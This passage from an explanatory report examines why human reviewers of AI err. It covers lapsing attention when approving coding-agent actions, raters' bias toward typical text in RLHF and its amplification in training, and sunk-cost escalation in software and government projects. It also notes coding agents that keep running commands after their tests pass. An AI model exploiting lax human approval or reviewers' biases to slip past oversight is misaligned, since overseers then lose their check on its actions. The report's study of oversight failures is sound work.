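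Users chose which mode to work in, so this was not an experiment. Those who chose the automated check may have had different tasks or more experience. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which caused serious harm, and the systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of the flagged sessions would be harmful. If they flagged 2,625 automated sessions, perhaps because those run longer and contain more that looks suspicious, the figure would be 2.4%. The two modes would look very different despite being equally safe.

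### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Reviewers might become less attentive over months of experience, much as they might during a long series of prompts in one afternoon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by the number of sessions they had completed. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of uninterrupted work by the agent.

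On one reading, these users are no longer vigilant. They have stopped checking actions in advance, and stopping the agent afterwards is no substitute when a command can delete a folder in under a second. Even the users who interrupt most often do so in fewer than one turn in ten.

Anthropic prefers a more favourable reading, in which users change their strategy as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. That could be a better use of attention, since most software mistakes are reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a separate sample from agents built on its models.

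Suppose experienced users interrupt more only because they use automatic approval more often. If sessions with and without automatic approval have similar numbers of turns, people would have to interrupt roughly 21% of turns with it and 1% without it to match the figures. A gap that large is possible but seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within the same mode. They may be paying closer attention or attempting harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic acknowledges.

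However, most interruptions have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a harmful action isn't among the leading reasons that Anthropic lists. A user could interrupt often to steer the work and still miss a command that leaks a password.

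The comparison also involves different people. It includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged around five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Because the default setting requires approval for each action, some of the increase may also come from people learning how to change it.

Data from another company do little to settle the matter. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records from the company's customers, counts supervision as low if the user was active for 30% of a turn or less. By that measure, supervision was low in 9% of the shorter turns and in 83% of the longest 0.1%. But a turn ends when the user steps in, so the user is bound to have done little in the longest turns. Jellyfish also can't distinguish users who interrupt the agent from users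 who give it more information.

### What developers say about their own checking

Developers who carefully check a coding agent's output don't always check its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same.

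The results offer little support for the idea that experienced users replace one safeguard with another. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more independence tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent can access. But the researchers did not report on interruptions in the same way, so some of these developers may have been watching the agent closely. Even so, when asked why they intervened, 65% of developers said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

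Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents tended to review agents' actions less carefully. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about problems probably doesn't cause the carelessness, since people who approve freely may run into more of them.

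Familiarity appears more directly in Salerno and colleagues' survey, where a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Interviewees described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and some said they granted an agent more permissions as they gained experience with it. These changes could be a familiarity effect, but they could also be a sensible response to an agent's good record. In the experiment with silent defects, people who had used agents more handled the defects no better or worse than others, but those who knew Python better handled them more successfully.

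Respondents may also overestimate how careful they are. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, and 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Only one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command, far fewer than we would expect if they were as careful as these respondents say they are.

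## Familiar text in the ratings that train models

A programmer who approves a dangerous command puts one project at risk. People who rate answers for an AI developer have a wider influence, because the developer uses their ratings to train a model that many others will use. If the raters favour familiar-sounding text, the model can learn to produce more of it.

### How ratings become a reward

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure with three steps, outlined in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025):

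1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that the gaps between scores match people's choices. In the usual version, a gap of 0 means that raters are equally likely to choose either answer, and a gap of 1 means that they choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time.
3. The developer trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

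A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model but aims for the same result.

Raters' choices don't come with reasons, so training rewards whatever influences those choices, including an answer's length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF turns a slight preference for longer answers into a much stronger tendency to write them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same process for answers that agree with the user.

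### A reward for typical text

In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that typicality bias, raters' preference for conventional text, gets into models through the ratings used to train them. They propose it as an explanation for mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving the same few answers. In one example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one about a coffee that got mugged each time.

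They model the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where:

- x is the prompt and y is an answer to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward implied by people's ratings.
- r_true(x, y) is how useful the answer really is.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model would write y in response to x. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no training on ratings.
- α (alpha) is the strength of the bias. If it is positive, raters prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers.
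- ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt.

The base model's probability is a proxy for typicality because the model gives a higher probability to wording that resembles the enormous body of text it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues expect raters to like typical text because of mere exposure and processing fluency. But the probability reflects what is common in the training text, which may differ from what a particular rater has read.

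### The test on 6,874 pairs

Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

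When one answer was one standard deviation more typical than the other, raters preferred it about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% if typicality made no difference.

Zhang and colleagues also analysed all 28,283 pairs, including those with unequal correctness, and adjusted for the difference. The estimates fell only slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49. This suggests that typicality can partly make up for a lack of correctness, as well as break ties.

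The researchers used a simpler measure for four other datasets, most of which had no separate correctness ratings. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often the preferred answer was also the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability. Across five base models, the rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7% and averaged about 58%. The lowest rate is within sampling error of 50%.

These rates are weaker evidence than the HelpSteer estimates. If correct answers tend to be more typical, even unbiased raters would produce rates above 50%. GPT-4 did the rating in one of the four datasets, so that result isn't evidence about people.

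### How training sharpens a preference

In the third step of RLHF, the developer looks for the model π* with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty. The penalty is β (beta) times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the base model. At the best balance, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so the quantity

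r(x, y) − β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp[r(x, y)/β]

where ∝ means "proportional to". Substituting Zhang and colleagues' reward adds the factor exp[(α/β) log π_ref], which is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. The result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp[r_true(x, y)/β], with γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises their base probabilities to the power γ and rescales them to the same total. Suppose three equally useful answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If γ is 2, their squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

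| γ | Most typical answer | Second answer | Least typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |

The least typical answer almost disappears even though nobody thought it was worse.

### The units of α

The formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the estimates of α, including 0.57, come from the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word). For an answer of 100 tokens, the average is the total divided by 100, so the α in the formula should be 0.0057. Using 0.57 with a β of 0.1 would wrongly give a γ of 6.7, and the most typical of the three answers would take a 99% share.

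| β | γ if α is 0.57 | γ if α is 0.0057 | Share of the most typical answer, using 0.0057 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.06 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 58 | 1.57 | 72% |
| 0.001 | 571 | 6.7 | 99% |

With the right units, the estimated bias barely changes the three answers unless the penalty is weak, because the answers are almost equally typical per token. One answer is six times as probable as another, but over 100 tokens their average log-probabilities differ by only 0.018.

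Most pairs of answers differ by far more. In the HelpSteer pairs, one standard deviation was about 0.6 per token, which corresponds to about 0.35 in reward. With a β of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the more typical answer by e^3.5, or about 33. The estimates are therefore compatible with a large effect on what a model writes, but they don't give a single γ because the right exponent depends on an answer's length.

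As written, the formula also implies that raters prefer shorter answers, other things being equal, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. But raters often prefer longer ones, as *Reward Bias Substitution* notes. If Zhang and colleagues had estimated α from whole-answer probabilities, they might have found a much smaller value, or even a negative one.

### What else could explain the ratings

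The HelpSteer result is a correlation. Nobody randomly assigned answers to be more or less typical, so typical answers may have been better in ways that the correctness rating missed, such as being clearer or better organised. Raters who found them more helpful for those reasons wouldn't be biased. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, so researchers could check part of this by matching pairs on coherence too.

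Very improbable text is often bad. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier findings that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the probability range. A few garbled answers among the HelpSteer pairs could therefore make raters' preference for typical text look stronger than it is.

Length could also contribute. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that very short texts can look unpredictable simply because a model has little context at the start. When they scored the one-word story "Silence" without its prompt, it was about three times as surprising per token as an ordinary story. Zhang and colleagues' formula takes the prompt into account, which should reduce this problem, but their analysis of matched pairs did not adjust for length. If longer answers were easier to predict per token and raters liked them for their length, part of α would be a length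 bias.

In Zhang and colleagues' other datasets, larger base models tended to agree with raters more often. Larger models may measure typicality better, but they may also give higher probabilities to good writing.

Even if raters prefer typical text for its own sake, the data can't show that familiarity is the reason, because nobody recorded what the raters had read. A rater who has seen thousands of chatbot answers may find their style familiar even if it was rare in the text the base model learned from.

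*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that raters slightly prefer certain words and that training entrenches this preference. The study scores a word by how much more often a trained model uses it than its base model does. If raters like the high-scoring words, they are favouring words that are less typical of the base model, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues' model predicts.

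The study's design would suit a test of typicality bias. The researchers made 30 pairs of abstracts, with many high-scoring words in one version and few in the other. The two versions averaged 105 and 104 words. A similar experiment could vary how typical the wording is while keeping the content fixed, and have some raters read one style for a week beforehand.

### Other causes of lost variety

Models can lose variety before any human rating affects them. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss through the training of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release a copy after each stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

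| Version | Imitating example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Both Think and Instruct had their largest loss while imitating example answers, a stage that doesn't compare preferences. Think had only two teacher models, whose answers may have been very similar. DPO does use preferences, but here they came largely from other models rather than human raters. Human typicality bias could have contributed only indirectly, for instance if those models had learned it from earlier ratings.

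Nik Khah and Bahreini found a similar pattern in two other model families. They measured how surprising each stage's stories were to a base model from the other family. In Zephyr, imitation made the stories 25% less surprising per token, and DPO did not add to this drop. In OLMo-2, the drop was 9% after imitation and 7% after DPO.

Less variety isn't always bad. On one set of programming tasks, Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38% of the decline in variety to correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest to wrong answers disappearing. In creative writing, Think and Instruct lost 63% of their variety, yet a language model judge chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

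Preference training can also reduce variety without typicality bias. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* shows that RLHF greatly overrepresents majority preferences. Suppose 55% of raters prefer one of two synonyms and the base model uses both equally often. With a β of 0.1, the trained model uses the majority's word 88% of the time. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that, for rewards in general, small differences in reward become exponentially large differences in probability, so a weak penalty can leave a model with effectively one answer.

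These explanations can work together, since a typicality bias could create the 55% majority. But if typicality bias is the main cause, models should converge on answers that the base model already favoured, whereas if small accidental differences in reward are the main cause, they should sometimes converge on answers that it rarely gave. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that equal rewards would leave the base model's proportions unchanged, so in their account convergence requires some difference in reward.

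Training does not have to reduce the variety of a model's output. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four models on human survey responses and human solutions to programming problems. The models began with too little variety in some cases and too much in others, and with enough human examples they moved towards the human level. However, these models learned by imitating human examples rather than from ratings, and Skobelev and colleagues note that distortions built into preferences persist however many ratings a developer collects.

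Zhang and colleagues also offer a remedy, in which a user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly. The remedy's success is weak evidence about the cause, because asking for several answers should help whatever made the model repetitive. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers worked about as well without probabilities as with them. On a set of simple questions, 100 answers from Llama 8B covered 94% of the possible answers when probabilities were included and 92% when they weren't. For GPT-4o, the figures were 87% and 93%.

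### When reviewers get more of what they favour

Typicality bias does little harm when a reviewer chooses between two equally good e-mails, but it matters more when the better answer is unusual. By the HelpSteer estimates, a correct but unconventional answer that is one standard deviation less typical than its rival has to be good enough to win 59% of comparisons on merit alone to win half of them in practice. A reviewer choosing between two diagnoses or designs might also prefer the more typical one, although the people in these datasets were rating helpfulness and weren't responsible for the consequences.

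Training could also make a conventional appearance less informative about whether an output is sound. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are sound, and at first 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the faulty ones look conventional. An output that looks conventional has about a 95% chance of being sound. If training makes 95% of sound outputs and 90% of faulty ones look conventional, that chance falls to about 90%, roughly the rate for all outputs. A reviewer who still finds the style reassuring would then be reassured by 90% of the faulty outputs, up from 40%.

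The process can repeat if a developer collects new ratings and trains the model again. In the example with three equally good answers and a γ of 2, the most typical answer rises from 60% to 78% after one round. If raters' idea of what is typical stays the same, it rises to 89% after a second round. If they have read so much of the model's work that its habits now seem typical, it rises to 94%. Both second-round figures assume that each round starts from the previous model. Nobody has measured whether raters' idea of what is typical shifts like this.

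Using language models as raters might weaken the loop, but it brings other problems. Nik Khah and Bahreini had models from each family compare stories written by the other. When asked which story was better, trained models showed no detectable increase over their base models in preference for predictable writing. The study could not rule out an increase of up to about five percentage points for the pairs that differed most. The trained models did much worse when asked which story was more creative. One of them preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time.

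## Continuing or halting AI work after investing in it

People who rate answers for an AI developer have usually put no work into those answers. But a user judging an output may have spent an hour prompting and correcting the model, and an organisation reviewing a system may have spent years and millions of dollars on it. Experiments with individuals have mainly measured how effort changes people's opinion of AI-made work. Most of the evidence on organisations comes from software projects that did not involve AI.

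### Effort and ownership

The IKEA effect is the tendency to value something more because one helped make it. Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann (2024), in *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI*, tested for it in an online experiment with 174 people in Germany. Participants valued images more when more human effort had gone into creating them with an AI.

Effort may also make people feel that a piece of work is theirs, a feeling psychologists call psychological ownership. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) asked 31 people to each produce four stories of 150 to 200 words. The participants wrote one story themselves and had GPT-3.5 write the other three from prompts of different lengths. They then rated their effort and sense of ownership from 1 to 7.

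| How they produced the story | Average time | Effort | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-word prompt | 5.3 minutes | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.9 minutes | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Prompt of 150 to 200 words | 8.4 minutes | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Without AI | 9.5 minutes | 4.4 | 6.3 |

People felt more ownership of a story when they wrote longer prompts, though even longer prompts in a second experiment brought no further increase. Longer prompts contained more of the plot, so the finished stories were closer to what people had written, and this resemblance may explain ownership better than effort does. Its correlation with ownership was 0.75, compared with 0.45 for time spent. Writing the longest prompts also took about as much effort as writing a story unaided but produced much less ownership.

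Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, came closer to isolating the effect of effort by making short prompts tedious to submit. People had to hold down a button for up to a minute in one version and move a slider up and down as many as 225 times in another. Writing a longer prompt reduced the chore. Among 29 people, the median rating of psychological ownership was 28 out of 100 with an ordinary button, 41 with the delay and 47.5 with the slider. Ownership was only weakly related to the prompt's length or its resemblance to the story, so the chore itself may have contributed. However, everyone used the ordinary button first, so part of the rise could have come from growing used to the task.

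By contrast, Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026), in *Delegated Minds*, found that using AI weakens people's sense of ownership. They had 138 people complete a writing task by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. Those with the assistant felt less in control, less invested in the text and less familiar with its content, which accounted for their weaker sense of ownership. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) similarly reports that AI assistance reduces creators' love for their own work.

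These findings are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Someone who spends an hour prompting will probably feel more ownership than someone who types three words, but less than someone who writes the whole text. If ownership makes people reluctant to discard their work, they should be less reluctant to discard AI-generated text than text they wrote themselves.

### Valuing an output and failing to reject it

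These experiments measured how people felt about an output, not whether they would reject a faulty one. Suppose a reviewer scores reports out of 100 and rejects any below 50, and spending an hour prompting the AI leads her to score its report five points higher. She will keep a report that she would otherwise have scored at 47. But if she finds an invented figure that lowers the score to 20, she will reject the report even with the extra five points.

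Her higher opinion could also be correct. A detailed prompt tells the model more about what she wants, so the report may suit her purpose better than one from a three-word prompt.

Ownership could even make her a better reviewer. In Rose and colleagues' experiment, people who used AI felt less responsible for the text because they felt less ownership of it. A reviewer who feels a report is hers may check it more carefully because she expects to answer for its mistakes. She might then catch more errors but be more reluctant to throw the report away.

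No published experiment appears to test which tendency is stronger, or whether earlier work makes people more likely to accept a faulty output or let a failing agent continue. The closest evidence is the experiment in which people kept a worse lottery ticket because they had worked for it.

Researchers have more often tested AI models themselves for sunk-cost effects. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no effect in the model gpt-oss-120B, whatever role or subject the prompt gave it. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave the model Jev two versions of Arkes and Blumer's investment problem. In all 2,000 responses, Jev declined to invest, but past spending raised the probability it assigned to investing by five to nine percentage points. These results may help predict how an agent would manage a project, but they are not evidence about the person supervising it.

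Coding agents often continue after their work looks finished. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), an agent using the model Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. This extra work accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in one agent program and 66% in another. Stopping at the first pass would have lowered the results by 0.3 points in the first program and 2.8 in the second. So a person who lets an agent continue at that point may be wasting money, but may also be paying for a small improvement.

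A reviewer might also be impressed by how much work an AI appears to have done. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 70 university students about creative works. Videos of the process and records of the time spent had the strongest influence on how students judged a work's value and authenticity. Such signs of effort also improved their opinion of AI-generated work. A log of an agent's six hours of work could have a similar effect, although a small survey about creative work is weak evidence for that.

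### How often software projects escalate

Escalation of commitment seems to be common in software projects. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, surveyed computer systems auditors in the United States and received 579 replies. They counted a project as escalated if it was in trouble and kept receiving resources even though the auditor thought the organisation should have stopped or redirected it.

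Experienced auditors, 361 in total, reported that an average of 38% of their last five projects had escalated, compared with 30% over their whole careers. Escalation lasted 21 months on average.

These percentages do not show how often managers are biased. Under Keil and colleagues' definition, a project can escalate even when the person in charge doesn't know it is in trouble, perhaps because subordinates are hiding the problems. The figures also depend on the auditors' judgment and on which projects they see. Auditors may be more likely to work on troubled projects, but companies that employ auditors may also manage their projects better.

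To study the causes of escalation, Keil and colleagues asked some auditors to describe a project that had escalated and others to describe one that had gone smoothly. The auditors then reported how the main decision-maker had behaved. The table shows how much each type of behaviour multiplied the odds that the project had escalated, after adjustment for project size.

| Behaviour the auditor reported | Possible cause | Odds multiplied by |
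|---|---|---|
| Cited past investment as a reason to continue | Sunk cost | 4.2 |
| Said the project had come too far or was too near its end to stop | Completion effect | 21.3 |
| Hid, distorted or put a positive spin on bad news | Concealment | 7.3 |
| Put personal interests first or feared reporting bad news | Conflicting interests | 3.7 |
| Would have looked bad if the project ended, or was closely identified with it | Self-justification | 3.6 |

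The completion effect had the largest figure, which fits Thorsteinson and Billings's finding that nearness to completion matters more than time spent. But the two are hard to separate in this survey. "We have come too far to quit now" counted towards the completion effect, though a manager could easily say it because of past spending.

The choice of comparison projects probably inflated all the figures. When a project is going smoothly, nobody has to argue for continuing it or hide its problems. Managers of troubled projects would therefore make such remarks more often even if the remarks did not influence the decision.

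Software managers can also misjudge how close a project is to completion. Keil and colleagues describe the "90% complete" syndrome, in which programmers' estimates of progress rise steadily to 90% and then barely move. Suppose a project that will take 20 months reaches a reported 90% after ten. At that rate, a manager would expect to finish in about another month, but ten months remain. If she continues, she may simply have been misled by a bad estimate. The engineer whose agent has converted nine of ten database modules could make the same mistake if the last module is much harder than the others.

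Controlled experiments provide better evidence of a sunk-cost effect. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* (Wang and Keil, 2007) pooled 20 of them and found a large effect, which was stronger for IT projects. Wang and Keil suggest that progress on software is hard to see, so people may wrongly believe they have done most of the work.

That explanation is plausible, but the software experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation* (Wang and Keil, 2005), an earlier version of the analysis, reports that results varied more than sampling error would explain.

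### California's child-support system

In 1988, the US Congress required each state to set up a single computer system for enforcing child support. The deadline was October 1995, but Congress later extended it by two years, according to the California State Auditor. California hired Lockheed Martin in 1992 to build its system in three years for $75.5 million.

The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported an early warning, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* describes several later ones.

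| Date | What officials had reason to know | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1994 | A report said the project was in trouble, with its cost up from $141 million to $152 million | Continued |
| 1995 | The estimated cost had reached $260 million and the system was unfinished | Continued |
| January 1997 | An independent firm thought it unlikely that anyone could ever solve the problems | Continued |
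| April 1997 | A legislative committee asked how bad a project had to become before the state considered ending it | Continued |
| September 1997 | The state's technology chief said the system did not work | Began preparing a repair plan |
| November 1997 | The state and Lockheed could not agree on repairs | Ended the project |

By then the state had spent about $100 million, and estimates of the final cost reached $345 million. Fewer than a dozen of California's 58 counties were using the system, according to Government Technology.

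The law gave officials a reason to persist that was unrelated to past spending. The Los Angeles Times' *State Admits Computer Woes as Penalty Deadline Nears* put the potential federal penalties for having no system at $4 billion. If the full $4 billion was at risk, another $100 million would have been worth spending as long as it raised the chance of avoiding the penalties by more than 2.5 percentage points. But the technology chief considered penalties extremely unlikely, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Sacramento Computer Woes Belie California's High Tech Image* (1999) gave a figure of $37 million. The law also required only that the state have a working system, which did not have to be this one.

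The contract was another obstacle. The Los Angeles Times' *Snarled Child Support Computer Project Dies* reports that when the state cancelled the contract, officials blamed Lockheed and said they would seek damages through arbitration. Officials could reasonably consider the expense of such a dispute because it was still to come. Political struggles and poor management also played a part. According to Government Technology, California had never terminated a computer project before, so officials had no precedent to follow.

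The timing is weak evidence against sunk cost as the main explanation. If past spending had been the strongest influence, stopping should have been hardest in November 1997, when the state had spent the most. Instead, the state stopped within weeks of the extended federal deadline. Past spending may still have delayed the decision, but nobody can observe what officials would have done if they had spent less.

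### Robodebt

The debt notices in the EDPS's list of flawed assumptions came from Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Robodebt used a fixed rule, not a model that learned from data. The rule divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

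This produced false debts for people whose income varied. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. The rule would assign her $1,000 of income every fortnight, so she would appear to have concealed that income while on benefits. If she couldn't prove otherwise, the government would demand money back. Eureka Street reports that the government demanded repayments from 526,000 people who did not owe the money.

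Several official inquiries examined the scheme. One of them, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), investigated six people referred by a royal commission. The legal publication LSJ describes the first legal warning, and Victoria Legal Aid records the Senate's intervention.

| Date | Who knew what | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | The social services department received advice that averaging did not accord with the law | A separate department, human services, kept developing the scheme |
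| March 2015 | A cabinet committee saw a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem | The committee approved it |
| Late 2016 | Critics said publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful | Human services paused the scheme in January 2017 |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, whom an official had misled, concluded that the scheme was lawful | The scheme resumed |
| June 2017 | A Senate committee questioned its legality and recommended putting it on hold | The scheme continued |
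| 2018 | The head of human services raised concerns about its legality with the department's chief lawyer | The scheme continued |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging broke the law | In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone |

Sunk cost cannot explain the original approval, because the government had not yet invested much in the scheme. The evidence for concealment is much stronger. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the social services department while it was helping to prepare the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people.

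Concealment also affected later decisions, because someone who knew only that the Ombudsman had cleared the scheme had a good reason to continue it, however much the government had spent. In signal detection terms, concealment lowered reviewers' sensitivity by removing evidence, whereas sunk cost would mainly have made them less willing to act on the evidence they had.

The government also had financial and political reasons to continue. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, the scheme was part of a package meant to save $1.5 billion over five years. To stop, the government would have had to give up expected savings and admit that many past debts were invalid.

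The cost of admitting a mistake can look like a sunk cost because it grows with past activity. Suppose an agency collects $10 million a week in invalid debts. If it admits the mistake after 50 weeks, it will have to repay $500 million. That repayment is still in the future, so an official who dreads it is not committing the sunk cost fallacy. But every week of delay adds another $10 million, so continuing makes financial sense for the agency only if it expects to avoid repayment altogether.

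Contracts seem to have mattered less here than in California, because government officials developed the scheme. The Australian Public Service Commission points to "entrenched legal views" and says almost all the officials it examined failed to challenge the status quo as concerns emerged. Self-justification could explain that behaviour, but so could deference to ministers or fear for one's career.

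### The institutional explanation

Some researchers think that calling such persistence irrational misses how organisations work. Zulkey (2023), in *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational*, describes a review of hundreds of papers by Nicholas Berente and colleagues. They identified four "logics", or standards, that people use to justify large projects:

- Economic logic considers costs and returns.
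- Innovation logic values being first or modernising an institution.
- Engineering logic relies on technical experts' ability to finish the work.
- Managerial logic follows rules, procedures and decision rights.

Denver's new airport opened 16 months late in 1995 after repeated trouble with an automated baggage system. Berente says the city wanted a next-generation airport and was prepared to keep paying for one. A decision that looks wasteful by economic logic could be reasonable for a city with that goal.

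The London Stock Exchange's Taurus project, a system for settling share trades, also fits this account. Peter Rawlins became the exchange's chief executive in 1989, after the project had begun, and said he doubted it from the start. But others had already approved funding and set up committees to monitor it, and he concluded that he could do little to stop it. The exchange cancelled Taurus in 1993 after spending more than £80 million. Rawlins had not chosen the project, so he cannot have let it continue at first in order to justify his own earlier decision.

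However, a decision can be justified by an accepted standard and still be bad. With four standards to choose from, an organisation can probably find one that supports almost any project. Robodebt had cabinet approval and, after April 2017, the Ombudsman's clearance, so continuing it could satisfy managerial logic even though the scheme was unlawful. The institutional account is more useful for explaining why capable people continue a project than for deciding whether they should.

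*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* goes further and argues that convincing cases of sunk-cost bias usually involve organisations, where causes such as competition are more likely than psychological ones. The two case histories partly support this, since legal pressure and concealment explain much of what happened. But an organisation's incentives and its members' biases can both affect a decision, and a case history rarely shows how much each contributed.

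### Cases chosen because they failed

Researchers usually choose cases of escalating projects because the projects went badly. *Cutting Your Losses* draws on more than 40 such cases in technology. Readers can learn from this kind of collection how managers get into trouble, but not how often persistence is a mistake, because it leaves out troubled projects that recovered and cancelled projects that would have succeeded.

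Of the 243 escalated projects in Keil and colleagues' survey, 23% were eventually completed successfully, although an auditor had thought the organisation should stop or redirect them. If finishing each project cost another $1 million and success were worth $5 million, a 23% chance of success would make continuing worth $1.15 million on average, slightly more than it cost. Most of the projects would still fail, and the decision to continue them would look foolish afterwards.

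The true success rate may be higher or lower. Auditors chose which projects to describe and may have remembered the worst ones. Some projects may have succeeded only because managers changed their plans. An organisation also learns little about its mistaken cancellations, since it never sees how those projects would have turned out.

### Decisions by AI companies

No published study appears to measure sunk cost effects in AI companies' decisions to continue training a model, release it or withdraw it. A company may complete an expensive training run because of what it has already spent, or because it expects the model to be valuable. Public records of finished models don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out runs that companies abandoned without announcing them.

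Research on takeovers suggests a way to study this question. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions* describes work by Guenzel that uses changes in share prices between a deal's announcement and completion. If a buyer has agreed to pay with a fixed number of its own shares, a rise in its share price makes the purchase more expensive. Guenzel found that attachment to these costs caused an 8% to 9% reduction in the rate at which buyers later sold the businesses. The effect did not appear in deals with a fixed dollar value.

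Researchers could test for a sunk-cost effect in AI companies by using unexpected changes in the price of rented computing power. Two companies might be halfway through similar training runs, with equally good test results and the same cost to finish, but one has spent $60 million and the other $40 million only because prices temporarily rose for the first. If the companies that had spent more finished their runs more often, across many such pairs, that would be evidence of a sunk-cost effect.

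Decisions about release would be harder to interpret because a company may not pay for all the harm its model causes. Suppose a company has spent $500 million training a model and then finds a serious flaw. It expects to earn $300 million if it releases the model. The flaw would cause $400 million of damage, of which the company would pay $50 million. Release would leave society $100 million worse off but the company $250 million better off. The company would have the same incentive to release the model if training had cost nothing.

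## What reduces reviewer error

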